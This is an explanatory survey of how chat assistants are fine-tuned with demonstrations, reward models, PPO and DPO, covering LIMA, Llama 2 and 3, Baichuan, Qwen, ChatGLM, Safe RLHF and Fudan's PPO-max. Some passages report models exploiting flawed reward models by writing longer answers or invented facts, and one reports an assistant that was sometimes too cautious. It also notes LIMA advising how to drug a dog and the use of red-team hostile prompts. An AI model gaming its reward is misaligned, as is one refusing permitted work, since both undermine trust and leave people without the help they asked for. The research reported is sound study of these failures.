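In May 2023 *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Meta and three universities, made a stronger case for supervised training. The team fine-tuned the 65B LLaMA model on just 1,000 examples, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, the how-to website wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, wrote 200 more, and drew the last 50 from a public collection of language tasks. The prompts were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

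The researchers were testing what they call the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the idea that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that further training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that further training.

Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other assistants. These are the shares of prompts on which they preferred LIMA's answer or saw no significant difference:

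| Compared with | LIMA as good or better |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |
| Bard | 58% |
| Claude | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

LIMA also did better than a 65B LLaMA model that the team had fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. In further tests on a 7B model, more varied prompts and better answers improved the results, but adding more examples of the same kind, up to 16 times as many, did not.

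LIMA's result against text-davinci-003 shows that a strong base model needs few demonstrations to become a passable assistant. It leaves open how much RLHF, which also uses comparisons, could improve that assistant. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with PPO, but the two assistants also had different base models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Zhou and colleagues didn't apply RLHF to LLaMA to see whether it would have improved on LIMA.

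LIMA was also less reliable than commercial assistants. An unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could produce a weak answer. Its training set had only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, and it responded safely to 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent. When a user asked how to drug a neighbour's barking dog without anyone noticing, LIMA suggested an antihistamine and explained which forms it comes in.

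### The sources that Meta credits

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, state where most parts of their method came from:

| Part of the training | Source they credit | What Meta changed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for the reward models | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | added a margin for strong preferences |
| Separate reward models | Anthropic's 2022 finding that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict | split one score into two, with a rule for combining them |
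| Rejection sampling | Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper and older work on text generation | fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers |
| PPO | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | used the combined reward |
| Ghost Attention | inspired by Anthropic's context distillation | applied the idea to instructions in long conversations |
| Safety prompts | Askell and colleagues, 2021 | kept the new answer only if it scored as safer |

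The Llama 2 paper cites no earlier source for the margin or the rule that combines the two rewards. OpenAI and Anthropic thus supplied most of the framework, and Meta mainly added ways to turn human judgements into a reward.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

Meta began supervised fine-tuning with public instruction data, including the FLAN collection that had done poorly in OpenAI's tests. Results improved when the researchers set aside millions of these examples and used several thousand better ones from paid annotators. They stopped collecting at 27,540 examples, about twice the number of prompts in InstructGPT's supervised stage, and noted that their results agreed with LIMA's.

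Meta then checked 180 examples by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. More demonstrations of that quality would have taught the model little, so Meta moved most of its annotation effort to comparisons of model answers.

Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two answers from different versions of the model. OpenAI had asked for rankings of four to nine answers, but Meta used pairs to collect as many different prompts as possible for the same effort. Annotators also recorded whether the chosen answer was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. They judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks. In the safety task, they wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and chose the safer answer, whereas Anthropic's red-teamers had chosen the more harmful one.

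Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 to 249,356. It added about 1.5 million public comparisons. Over a million came from Stack Exchange votes, and the rest included OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's dialogues. With the public data, Meta could train reward models before its own comparisons were ready. Meta kept the public data in the mixture because it did no measurable harm and might make the reward models harder to exploit.

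Meta's weekly schedule resembles Anthropic's and also kept the reward models up to date with the latest assistant's answers. As those answers improved, annotators found them harder to compare and marked a sharply higher share of pairs as nearly equal. Despite its earlier plans for BlenderBot, Meta used no data from users of its products for pretraining or supervised fine-tuning.

### Two reward models and a margin

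Because Anthropic had found a conflict between helpfulness and safety, Meta trained a separate reward model for each. Both started from versions of the chat model so that they would contain the same information as the chat model. A reward model with less information might give high scores to invented facts.

Both reward models use InstructGPT's loss with one addition, a margin m(r) that depends on the annotator's rating r:

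$$L = -\log \sigma\left(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r) - m(r)\right)$$

Here y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. If they score 1.2 and 0.4, the loss without a margin is 0.37. In one setting Meta tested, the margin is 1 for a "significantly better" answer and 0 for a "negligibly better" one. A margin of 1 raises the loss to −log σ(−0.2), or 0.80, so training pushes the two scores further apart.

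The margin slightly raised the helpfulness model's accuracy, from 79.1% to 80.4% on pairs with a clear winner and from 62.5% to 63.0% overall. It also made the scores more extreme, which Touvron and colleagues warn could cause problems for PPO. For the safety model, they added a further term that trains it to recognise unsafe answers directly, and this raised the share of unsafe answers it caught from 73% to 90%.

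The final helpfulness model predicted annotators' choices 63.2% of the time on Meta's helpfulness data, and the safety model was right 64.5% of the time on the safety data. GPT-4, asked to pick the better answer in the same pairs, scored about 58% on each set. Both Meta models scored below the 72% that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT, but many of Meta's pairs were nearly tied. On pairs with a clear winner, the helpfulness model scored 80.7% and the safety model 94.3%.

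### How the two rewards combine

During PPO each answer needs a single reward. Meta chose between the two scores with this rule:

$$R = \begin{cases} S & \text{if Meta tagged the prompt as risky, or if } S < 0.15 \\ H & \text{in all other cases} \end{cases}$$

Here S and H are the answer's safety and helpfulness scores, each between 0 and 1. Only S counts on prompts that the researchers had tagged because they might draw out unsafe answers. On every other prompt H counts, unless S is below 0.15, in which case S counts instead.

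Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt scores 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety. Since 0.10 is below the threshold, the reward is the safety score, 0.10. If the safety score were 0.20, the reward would be the helpfulness score, 0.80. Meta then converts the reward to an unbounded scale, on which 0.10 becomes −2.2 and 0.80 becomes 1.4. Finally, it standardises the result and subtracts a KL penalty.

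With Sparrow's reward, an answer could break a rule and still get a high reward if people liked it enough. Under Meta's rule, helpfulness can't make up for a safety score below 0.15. Above 0.15, the safety score doesn't affect the reward on untagged prompts. One of Meta's examples, an answer explaining how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up, scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. On an untagged prompt, its reward would be 0.98.

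Meta set the threshold at 0.15, which seldom flags safe answers but misses many unsafe ones. On its safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but these were only 55% of all the unsafe answers. The tags are therefore important, because Meta used the safety score for any prompt tagged as risky, however high or low that score was.

### Rejection sampling before PPO

Meta produced five successive RLHF versions, V1 to V5. Up to V4, it used only rejection sampling. In each round, the current 70B model generated several answers to every prompt, the best available reward model scored them, and Meta fine-tuned on the top answer with the ordinary next-token loss. Meta thus used the selected answers as training data, whereas Anthropic had used the same kind of selection to collect better comparisons and DeepMind had used it to choose which answer to show a user.

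PPO draws one answer per prompt and updates the model after each batch, so later answers come from an improved model. In rejection sampling, all of a round's answers come from the model from the start of the round. This method tries more answers per prompt but updates the model less often. It also discards low-scoring answers, while PPO learns from them by making them less likely. Touvron and colleagues consider the practical difference smaller than it first appears, because Meta repeated the procedure over several rounds.

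Sampling more answers raises the best score in the set but not the typical score, so the possible gain grows with the number of samples. The answers also have to differ from one another. Meta controlled how much they differed through the temperature, which sets how random the sampling is, and had to readjust it as training changed the model.

Meta trained V3 only on answers selected from V2's output, and V3 was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier versions. When Meta added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training set, the problem largely disappeared. OpenAI had responded when InstructGPT lost skills by mixing pretraining text into its PPO training, which Meta's PPO objective does not do.

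Meta used only the 70B model to generate answers for rejection sampling, then trained the smaller models on the selected answers. This is much like imitation training, except that Meta owned the model being copied. The researchers didn't study how this affected the smaller models.

After V4, Meta applied PPO to the model that rejection sampling had produced. The KL penalty coefficient was 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the larger ones, and training ran for 200 to 400 iterations. For the 70B model, each iteration took about 330 seconds, for a total of 18 to 37 hours.

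### Ghost Attention and safety prompts

Early RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat would stop following a user's initial instructions after a few messages. If told at the start to act as Napoleon, for example, the assistant would comply briefly and then drop the role. To correct this, Meta devised Ghost Attention, a method that alters the training data.

Meta's researchers take a conversation, attach an instruction to every user message, and have the latest model write answers. They then delete the instruction from every message except the first and fine-tune the model on the last answer. The model learns to answer as if the user had just repeated the instruction. This method is similar to Anthropic's context distillation.

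In a human evaluation, the assistant without Ghost Attention recalled a persona or hobby from the first message 10% of the time by the fourth turn, and never by the sixth. With Ghost Attention, it recalled them every time through turn 20. The evaluation covered only public figures and hobbies, two subjects also used in the training examples. Meta reports that the assistant also followed kinds of instructions that were not in those examples, such as answering only in haiku, but gives only sample responses, not a measured rate.

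Meta used context distillation to make Llama 2-Chat safer. It placed a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a hostile prompt, collected the model's answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the sentence. This sometimes made good answers vaguer, so Meta kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original.

Meta's researchers also tested whether safety training reduced helpfulness, as Anthropic's results suggested it might. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and increased the safety examples from none to about 100,000. Average safety scores rose substantially. Helpfulness scores stayed level, which they attribute to the large amount of helpfulness data. However, both scores came from Meta's own reward models, and the researchers acknowledge that the assistant was sometimes too cautious.

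### The comparison with ChatGPT

Three annotators compared each pair of answers from the 70B Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT, on about 4,000 prompts. Llama 2-Chat won 36% of the comparisons and tied 31.5%, which leaves 32.5% for ChatGPT. Meta describes the two assistants as on par, and lists several limits:

- Real users ask for many more kinds of thing than 4,000 prompts can cover.
- The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks.
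- In longer conversations, annotators judged only the final answer.
- Judgements of helpfulness are subjective, and other prompts or instructions could change the result.

The lack of coding prompts probably helped Llama 2-Chat. Its 70B base model solved 29.9% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5. The result also depended on the system prompt, a general instruction placed before the conversation. Meta gave ChatGPT the system prompt it had written for Llama 2-Chat. When Meta removed that prompt, Llama 2-Chat's share of wins rose to 44%, an increase more than twice the original gap between the two assistants.

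Annotators' preference for Llama 2-Chat didn't always mean its answer was more accurate. On some factual questions, both assistants were right and annotators preferred Llama 2-Chat's style. Meta's fine-tuning and RLHF raised the 70B model's score on TruthfulQA from 50% to 64%, but ChatGPT scored 78%.

Llama 2-Chat 34B beat Vicuna 33B on more than 75% of prompts. This suggests that Meta's full pipeline works better than imitation training, though Llama 2-Chat also had the newer base model.

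### Why the paper could serve as a second template

Touvron and colleagues wrote that they hoped their openness would let others reproduce fine-tuned models and make them safer. OpenAI had published its method but not its models' weights, and Anthropic had published human preference comparisons. Meta released both a base model and the finished assistant, so a developer could repeat the training from the same starting point and compare results, or continue training the assistant itself.

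The paper also showed how to start using a reward model with rejection sampling instead of PPO, whose failed runs had discouraged many teams. A developer who could generate answers and run supervised fine-tuning already had most of the software needed. The paper's accounts of what went wrong, such as V3's bad rhymes, also let developers avoid the same mistakes.

Unlike LIMA, which emphasised demonstrations, the Llama 2 paper argues for comparisons. Many of the Llama 2 researchers had favoured supervised data when the project began, but found reinforcement learning more effective for the time and money. They argue that a model trained on demonstrations also learns from the careless ones and can't write much better than the best annotators. People can still choose the better of two answers when they couldn't have written either. Llama 2 applied this reasoning, which was also behind the 2017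 backflip experiment, to an assistant that often wrote as well as its annotators.

Meta did not release its 1.4 million comparisons or its reward models, so a developer who wanted to follow the whole recipe still had to pay for human judgements or make do with public ones.

### Llama 3

In its next generation of models, Meta replaced PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO) as the last stage of training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta first trained a reward model and used it for rejection sampling, then fine-tuned the base model on the selected answers and other data, some of it synthetic. Meta still called this step supervised fine-tuning, although a model had written many of the answers. The DPO stage then trained the model on comparisons without using a reward model or reinforcement learning.

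Meta worked in rounds, as it had with Llama 2-Chat. For DPO it mostly used the newest comparisons, collected from the best models of the previous rounds, so that the training answers resembled those the current model would write. It also excluded formatting tokens, such as the one that ends an answer, from the loss. These tokens appear in both the better and the worse answer, so training would otherwise push their probability up and down at the same time. Another change kept the probability of the preferred answers from falling during training.

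*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that Meta also tried PPO for Llama 3 and found that DPO needed less computing for large models and performed better. The review contrasts Llama 3 with model families that use RLHF, but Meta still used a reward model to select the answers on which it fine-tuned Llama 3 before DPO.

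## What did Chinese developers take from the published papers?

The first Chinese rivals to ChatGPT appeared in March 2023. The search company Baidu unveiled ERNIE Bot, and Zhipu AI, which works closely with Tsinghua University, released ChatGLM. Baidu said it used supervised fine-tuning and RLHF in training but gave no details, and Zhipu described its RLHF in detail only a year later. Much better evidence comes from the reports that the start-up Baichuan and the technology group Alibaba published on their assistants in September 2023.

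Baichuan and Alibaba used all three stages of the InstructGPT pipeline, and both credited parts of their methods to OpenAI and Anthropic. But Chinese developers had to produce their own comparisons of Chinese answers, a list of what Chinese users ask for, and a version of PPO that ran reliably, because the papers couldn't supply these.

### What Baidu and Zhipu claimed

In its press release of 16 March, Baidu (2023) listed supervised fine-tuning and RLHF among six techniques used to train ERNIE Bot. It didn't say how many demonstrations or comparisons it used, or which reinforcement learning algorithm. Zou (2023), in *Baidu's Share Price Tumbles As It Unveils AI-powered Ernie Bot*, also noted that the company had disclosed little about the model's parameters.

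A month later Baidu's chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, said on state television that the company had developed ERNIE Bot entirely by itself, according to CGTN (2023). This is compatible with the press release, because a company can apply a published training method to models it built itself, and Baidu had its own ERNIE language models from 2019 and its own dialogue model, PLATO. The Decoder's *Baidus unveils Ernie Bot 3.5* reported that Baidu claimed to have used several stages of supervised fine-tuning and a "multi-stage reward system" for the later ERNIE 3.5. This description suggests a reward model but is too vague to compare with InstructGPT.

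Zhipu published its detailed account in April 2024. Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) write in *ChatGLM-RLHF* that ChatGLM, like ChatGPT, went through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. They ran their experiments on a third-generation 6B model and a 32B model, so their results don't show how Zhipu trained the first ChatGLM. Zhipu's open models, including those for code and images, had more than 10 million downloads from Hugging Face alone in 2023, according to *ChatGLM* (2024).

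### Baichuan 2

Baichuan trained two base models from scratch, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and turned each into an assistant. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 100,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, nearly four times as many as Meta used for Llama 2-Chat. The labellers judged helpfulness and harmlessness by principles "similar to Claude", the assistant whose principles Anthropic had published that May. A senior annotator checked a sample from each group of crowdworkers and rejected batches that fell short.

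Baichuan trained its reward model with InstructGPT's loss function, using only answers from Baichuan 2 models of different sizes and stages of training. Adding answers from public datasets or other companies' models did not make it more accurate. Meta had kept public comparisons in its reward model's training data because they did no measurable harm, so neither company found much direct benefit in other developers' data once it had enough of its own.

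Baichuan graded the difference between two answers on a five-step scale that closely follows Meta's. The reward model's accuracy rose with the size of the difference, as Meta had found for Llama 2:

| Difference between the answers | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| unsure | 54.5% |
| negligibly better | 61.1% |
| slightly better | 70.2% |
| better | 77.8% |
| significantly better | 81.5% |

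Guessing would give 50%, so the reward model had little to offer on the closest pairs.

The last stage was PPO, with the usual four models. Baichuan trained the value model alone for 20 steps before it started updating the assistant, then ran 350 iterations, within Meta's range of 200 to 400. It lowered the KL coefficient from 0.2 to 0.005 during training. InstructGPT kept its coefficient at 0.02, but the figures are not directly comparable because the penalty's strength also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

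### Baichuan's safety training

Ten annotators with internet security experience first wrote safety prompts, and Baichuan used passages from its pretraining data to create about 1,000 prompts with answers. The annotators then guided 50 outsourced workers, who produced 200,000 hostile prompts by attacking an early version of the assistant.

Baichuan began safety training with DPO, which Yang and colleagues say made efficient use of a small amount of data on particular weaknesses. Baichuan then ran PPO with a reward model that combined helpfulness and harmlessness. It was using DPO in 2023, before Meta adopted it for Llama 3, but to prepare for PPO rather than replace it.

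In Baichuan's own evaluation, safety training made its assistant much less harmful and left its helpfulness largely unchanged. Baichuan also compared its assistants with others on 70,000 prompts in seven categories. Its 13B assistant and Llama 2-Chat 13B both averaged about 99% on six of the categories, which covered subjects such as discrimination, profanity and mental health. Nearly all of the gap between them came from the seventh, "sensitive topics", where Baichuan's assistant scored 87% and Meta's 53%. This category probably reflects local expectations that Meta hadn't trained for. Chinese content rules probably shaped the safety data too, since ERNIE Bot gave state-approved answers to taboo questions when AFP tested it, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Talk about something else Chinese AI chatbot toes party line* (2023).

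### Qwen

*Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes versions of Alibaba's Qwen language models with 1.8 to 14 billion parameters and cites sources for almost every step. Following InstructGPT, the Qwen team had people write natural conversations for many kinds of task. They left out data built from fixed prompt templates because it might limit what the assistant could do.

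Alibaba arranged these conversations in ChatML, an OpenAI format with markers that separate general instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's answers. The training loss counted only the assistant's answers, so the model didn't learn to write the user's part. Qwen's training on instructions began before supervised fine-tuning, because Alibaba had already mixed instruction data into pretraining.

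Alibaba first trained the reward model on a large, rough set of comparisons, following Anthropic's method of preference model pretraining. It then fine-tuned the model on better comparisons of Qwen's own answers. Annotators scored the answers, and Alibaba built the comparisons from those scores, whereas InstructGPT's contractors had ranked answers against each other.

For PPO, Alibaba cites both InstructGPT and the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. The company sampled two answers to each prompt, which worked better in its internal tests, and trained the value model alone for the first 50 steps. It also mixed pretraining text into PPO to reduce the alignment tax, as OpenAI had done in PPO-ptx.

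Alibaba's findings on the alignment tax differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI could not remove its losses in reading comprehension by strengthening the KL penalty. Alibaba found that the penalty alone was enough to protect reading comprehension and common sense, and that adding pretraining text mattered mainly for mathematics and code. Alibaba limits this finding to its particular reward model. The pretraining text had an effect only when there was far more of it than PPO data. Giving it too much weight held back the training on preferences, while too little barely reduced the tax.

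| Part of the training | Baichuan 2 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Model for the demonstrations | principles similar to Claude's | InstructGPT's varied, natural tasks |
| Reward model | InstructGPT's loss | Anthropic's preference model pretraining, then fine-tuning |
| Classification of prompts | over 200 categories in three tiers | about 6,600 tags |
| Value model trained alone | 20 steps | 50 steps |
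| KL coefficient | 0.2, falling to 0.005 | 0.04 |

To test the result, Alibaba wrote 300 instructions in Chinese on knowledge, language understanding, creative writing, coding and mathematics. For each instruction, three annotators ranked the answers from Qwen 7B and Qwen 14B after supervised fine-tuning, Qwen 14B after RLHF, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The RLHF model beat GPT-3.5 clearly more often than either supervised model did, but it fell behind GPT-4.

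The two 14B models shared a base model, so comparing them gives more direct evidence for RLHF than comparing models from different companies. But the RLHF model, like InstructGPT, also benefited from extra human judgements.

### Chinese comparisons and prompts

The public comparisons from OpenAI and Anthropic were in English, and people had made them by judging other companies' models. Bai and colleagues at Alibaba tested how well such judgements carried over. These are the shares of pairs in which the reward model chose the answer people preferred, before and after fine-tuning on comparisons of Qwen's answers:

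| Test comparisons | After preference model pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen answers, before RLHF | 62.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen answers, including RLHF versions | 61.6% | 69.7% |
| Anthropic helpfulness, base phase | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| Anthropic helpfulness, online phase | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| OpenAI summaries | 69.6% | 70.0% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on Qwen's answers by 12 and 8 percentage points, and slightly lowered it on Anthropic's data. A model that judged answers well in general therefore still needed training on local comparisons. The results don't isolate the effect of language, because the annotators, the guidelines and the models that wrote the answers also differed.

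At Fudan University, Zheng and colleagues used Anthropic's comparisons for their English reward model and hired annotators to label 39,000 pairs of answers for a Chinese one. The Chinese model was more accurate, despite having a fifth as many training pairs. The researchers attribute this to the Chinese pairs usually having one answer that was much better than the other, while the answers in many of the English pairs were close in quality.

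Even so, the Chinese reward model had a serious fault. When its scores differed most from human judgments, it had given the higher score to a much longer answer that usually contained invented facts. In response to a question about an Olympic gymnast, one answer gave his correct date and place of birth. A longer answer got both wrong and added a career at the Sydney Olympics, but the reward model scored it well above the correct one.

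Developers also lacked prompts like OpenAI's, because its customers' requests were not public. Baichuan and Alibaba drew up detailed classifications of possible requests and selected prompts to cover them. Alibaba also considered how complex each prompt was. Zhipu sorted prompts by the user's intention and used a classifier to remove those that were unclear or impossible to answer, such as a request for tomorrow's winning lottery number.

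### Making PPO stable

Zheng and colleagues at Fudan studied why PPO so often failed. In a typical failed run, the assistant learned a pattern that the reward model scored too highly and used it everywhere, so its answers became longer and more uniform. They called this "pattern collapse".

One remedy limits how much any single reward can affect training:

$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma_r},\; -\delta,\; \delta\right)$$

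Here r is the reward model's score, r̄ the average of past scores, σ_r their standard deviation and δ the limit. Suppose past scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and an answer scores 8. The normalised reward is (8 − 2)/1.5 = 4. If δ is 2, training uses 2 instead, which reduces the influence of an answer that fools the reward model. In some runs, clipping alone only delayed the collapse, and the researchers recommend combining a fairly loose limit with other measures.

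The most important of these was the KL penalty. Anthropic had used a coefficient of 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. Zheng and colleagues at Fudan used 0.05 and found the penalty critical for longer training. They also recommended training the value model before PPO begins, so that it gives useful estimates from the start. Baichuan and Alibaba both did this a few months later, though neither credited Fudan.

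Zheng and colleagues at Fudan tried running PPO directly on a base model, without supervised fine-tuning. The model's command of language deteriorated badly, and they concluded that the supervised stage is necessary. But Anthropic had started reinforcement learning from base models in December 2022 without a similar deterioration. Model size may explain the difference, since Fudan's experiments used mainly a 7B model and Anthropic's models were as large as 52B. Anthropic also had much more preference data.

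Training remained stable for 10,000 steps with the full set of measures in PPO-max. On English prompts about harmful subjects, people preferred the PPO-max model's answer 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5%. On ordinary English requests, the figures were 44% and 30%. When the team used GPT-4 to compare its models with ChatGPT on harmlessness, PPO-max reduced the share of losses to ChatGPT from 45% to 24% in English and from 37% to 29% in Chinese. The researchers claim alignment comparable to ChatGPT's, but write in their evaluation that their models still lag behind it.

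PPO-max was designed to keep training stable rather than to produce the best possible assistant. PPO lowered the Chinese model's score on C-Eval, a set of exam questions in 52 subjects, and adding pretraining text made the drop smaller.

### Safety as a separate constraint

InstructGPT's training gives each answer a single score, so an answer can score well by being very helpful even if it is somewhat harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University (2023) instead set a limit on harm and trained the assistant to be as helpful as possible within it.

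Their crowdworkers first mark each answer as safe if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, and as unsafe otherwise. They then compare two answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. With a single ranking, workers would have to decide for themselves which quality mattered more.

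The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model R. The harmlessness comparisons and safety labels train a cost model C, with the loss

$$L_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l)\big)$$

Here y_w is the more harmful answer and y_l the less harmful one. The label s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is InstructGPT's reward loss applied to harm. The other two terms push the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. An unsafe answer with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss through its label term, while one with a cost of −2 adds 2.13. A cost of zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, whereas the zero point of InstructGPT's scores was arbitrary.

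Reinforcement learning then has to solve

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d \le 0$$

where x is the prompt, y the assistant's answer, and d a constant that makes the limit stricter or looser. To solve this, the researchers train the assistant to maximise R − λC and keep adjusting the weight λ. When the average cost is over the limit, λ rises, and when it is under the limit, λ falls.

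Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and a refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −1. With λ at 1, the harmful answer scores 3 − 1 = 2 and the refusal scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so training favours the harmful answer. If this raises the average cost above the limit, λ rises. With λ at 2, the harmful answer scores 1 and the refusal scores 2.5, so training favours the refusal.

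Meta had also trained separate models for helpfulness and safety, but chose between their scores with a fixed threshold. Safe RLHF adjusts the balance between the two as the assistant changes. Its weakness is that it limits only the average cost. With d at 0, three answers with costs of −2, −2 and 3 satisfy the limit because they average −0.33, although the third is clearly unsafe. Dai and colleagues would have preferred a limit on every answer but found it impractical for reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that the method does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit.

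The researchers started from a reproduction of Alpaca, so their supervised stage relied on answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They then collected their own comparisons and ran three rounds of training, adding new hostile prompts from the second round on. Human evaluators found the final model more helpful and less harmful than the original. The team released its data and code. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one later variant of the method, SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning.

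At least five of the paper's eight authors also worked on Baichuan 2. Baichuan's safety test drew on *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset from the same group. *BeaverTails* had already used the adjustable weight λ with PPO. But the Baichuan report describes a single reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the company apparently adopted the group's ideas about testing but not the separate constraint.

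### Length bias and the choice between PPO and DPO

Zhipu collected 221,866 comparisons, mainly to improve ChatGLM in Chinese. It told annotators in its guidelines to mark down answers that unexpectedly mixed Chinese and English, a fault that was not relevant to the English-language papers.

People tend to prefer longer answers, and a reward model can learn to reward length instead of quality. To prevent this, Hou and colleagues grouped the comparisons by the difference in length between the two answers. If the longer answer won 700 of the pairs that differed by 50 to 100 tokens and lost 300, they would balance the group so that longer answers won and lost equally often. Length would then no longer predict the winner.

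Scores also varied between tasks, since the reward model might rate most stories higher than most mathematical answers. Zhipu therefore generated a reference answer to every prompt in advance and rewarded the assistant for the difference between its score and the reference's. A story that scores 3.2 against a reference of 3.0 gets a reward of 0.2, while a mathematical answer that scores 0.5 against a reference of −1.0 gets 1.5.

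RLHF also damaged small but useful behaviors. The assistant called itself ChatGLM after supervised fine-tuning, but after RLHF it called itself only an AI assistant and sometimes produced invalid JSON, a format that other programs need to read. Zhipu's fix resembled PPO-ptx, but it mixed in human-written answers to particular tasks instead of pretraining text.

Hou and colleagues trained versions with PPO and with DPO. GPT-4 graded their answers to AlignBench, a set of 683 questions in Chinese, on a scale from 1 to 10:

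| | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6B model, score | 4.58 | 4.80 | 4.90 |
| 32B model, score | 6.37 | 6.68 | 6.75 |
| 6B model, average tokens per answer | 255 | 428 | 237 |
| 32B model, average tokens per answer | 306 | 411 | 380 |

PPO did slightly better than DPO at both sizes. The scores may understate PPO's advantage, because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and DPO's were longer. Hou and colleagues write that both methods made answers longer, but their figures show that PPO shortened the 6B model's answers, so PPO's improvement at that size can't have come from length.

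Human annotators also compared the 32B models' answers to 400 Chinese instructions. They preferred the PPO model's answer 30% of the time and the supervised model's 15%, and called the rest ties. PPO helped most with creative writing, where its answers were preferred 40% to 8%. In mathematics the margin was only 16% to 14%, probably because the reward model was better at judging style than at checking reasoning.

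PPO also required a lot of computation. Training the 32B model took 8 to 16 servers, each with eight processors, for two to three days, and generating the answers took more than 80% of that time. DPO uses answers written in advance and can run on the same software as supervised fine-tuning. Zhipu still trained a reward model for DPO and used it to select the pairs of answers, so its version of DPO kept two of InstructGPT's three stages.

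### Chinese assistants without PPO

These reports come from teams that got PPO to work, so they probably make it look more common than it was. Zheng and colleagues observed in July 2023 that most developers trying to make open models safer did so by adding suitable examples to supervised fine-tuning. Alibaba's report treats the RLHF model as a separate, improved version of Qwen-Chat but lists only Qwen-Chat among the released models, so people who downloaded the assistant may have received one trained without PPO.

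DeepSeek used DPO for at least one assistant. Hou and colleagues tested two chat versions of its 67B model on AlignBench, and the version labelled DPO scored 6.69, compared with 6.43 for the other. DPO had improved the score of Zhipu's 32B model by a similar amount. Baidu also moved towards DPO. When it launched ERNIE Bot, it named RLHF as a training method. For the later ERNIE 4.5 family, Baidu's *ERNIE 4.5 0.3B PT* lists supervised fine-tuning combined with either DPO or Unified Preference Optimization, its own modified reinforcement learning method.

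## Which of the three stages could be replaced?

Reinforcement learning with PPO proved the easiest of the three stages to replace. DPO, which DeepSeek, Baidu and Meta came to use for at least some of their assistants, replaces both PPO and the reward model. Developers can also drop the reward model where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but for ordinary conversation they still need preferences from people or from another model. In January 2025 DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning when it trained a large base model to reason. It restored that stage for its main model, DeepSeek-R1, because the first model was weak at writing and its answers were hard to read.

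### How DPO works

A Stanford team, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO in May 2023. It has the same aim as InstructGPT's last stage, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model. For any reward r, a known formula gives the language model that strikes the best balance between the two:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

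Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned model, and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. Z(x) scales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The best model therefore starts from the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward answers. Developers can't use the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt.

The formula also works in reverse. Given a language model, it yields the reward for which that model would be the best one:

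$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

A reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Since both answers have the same prompt, the term with Z(x) is the same for both and cancels out. The loss that remains contains only the model in training, π_θ, and the reference model:

$$L_{DPO} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

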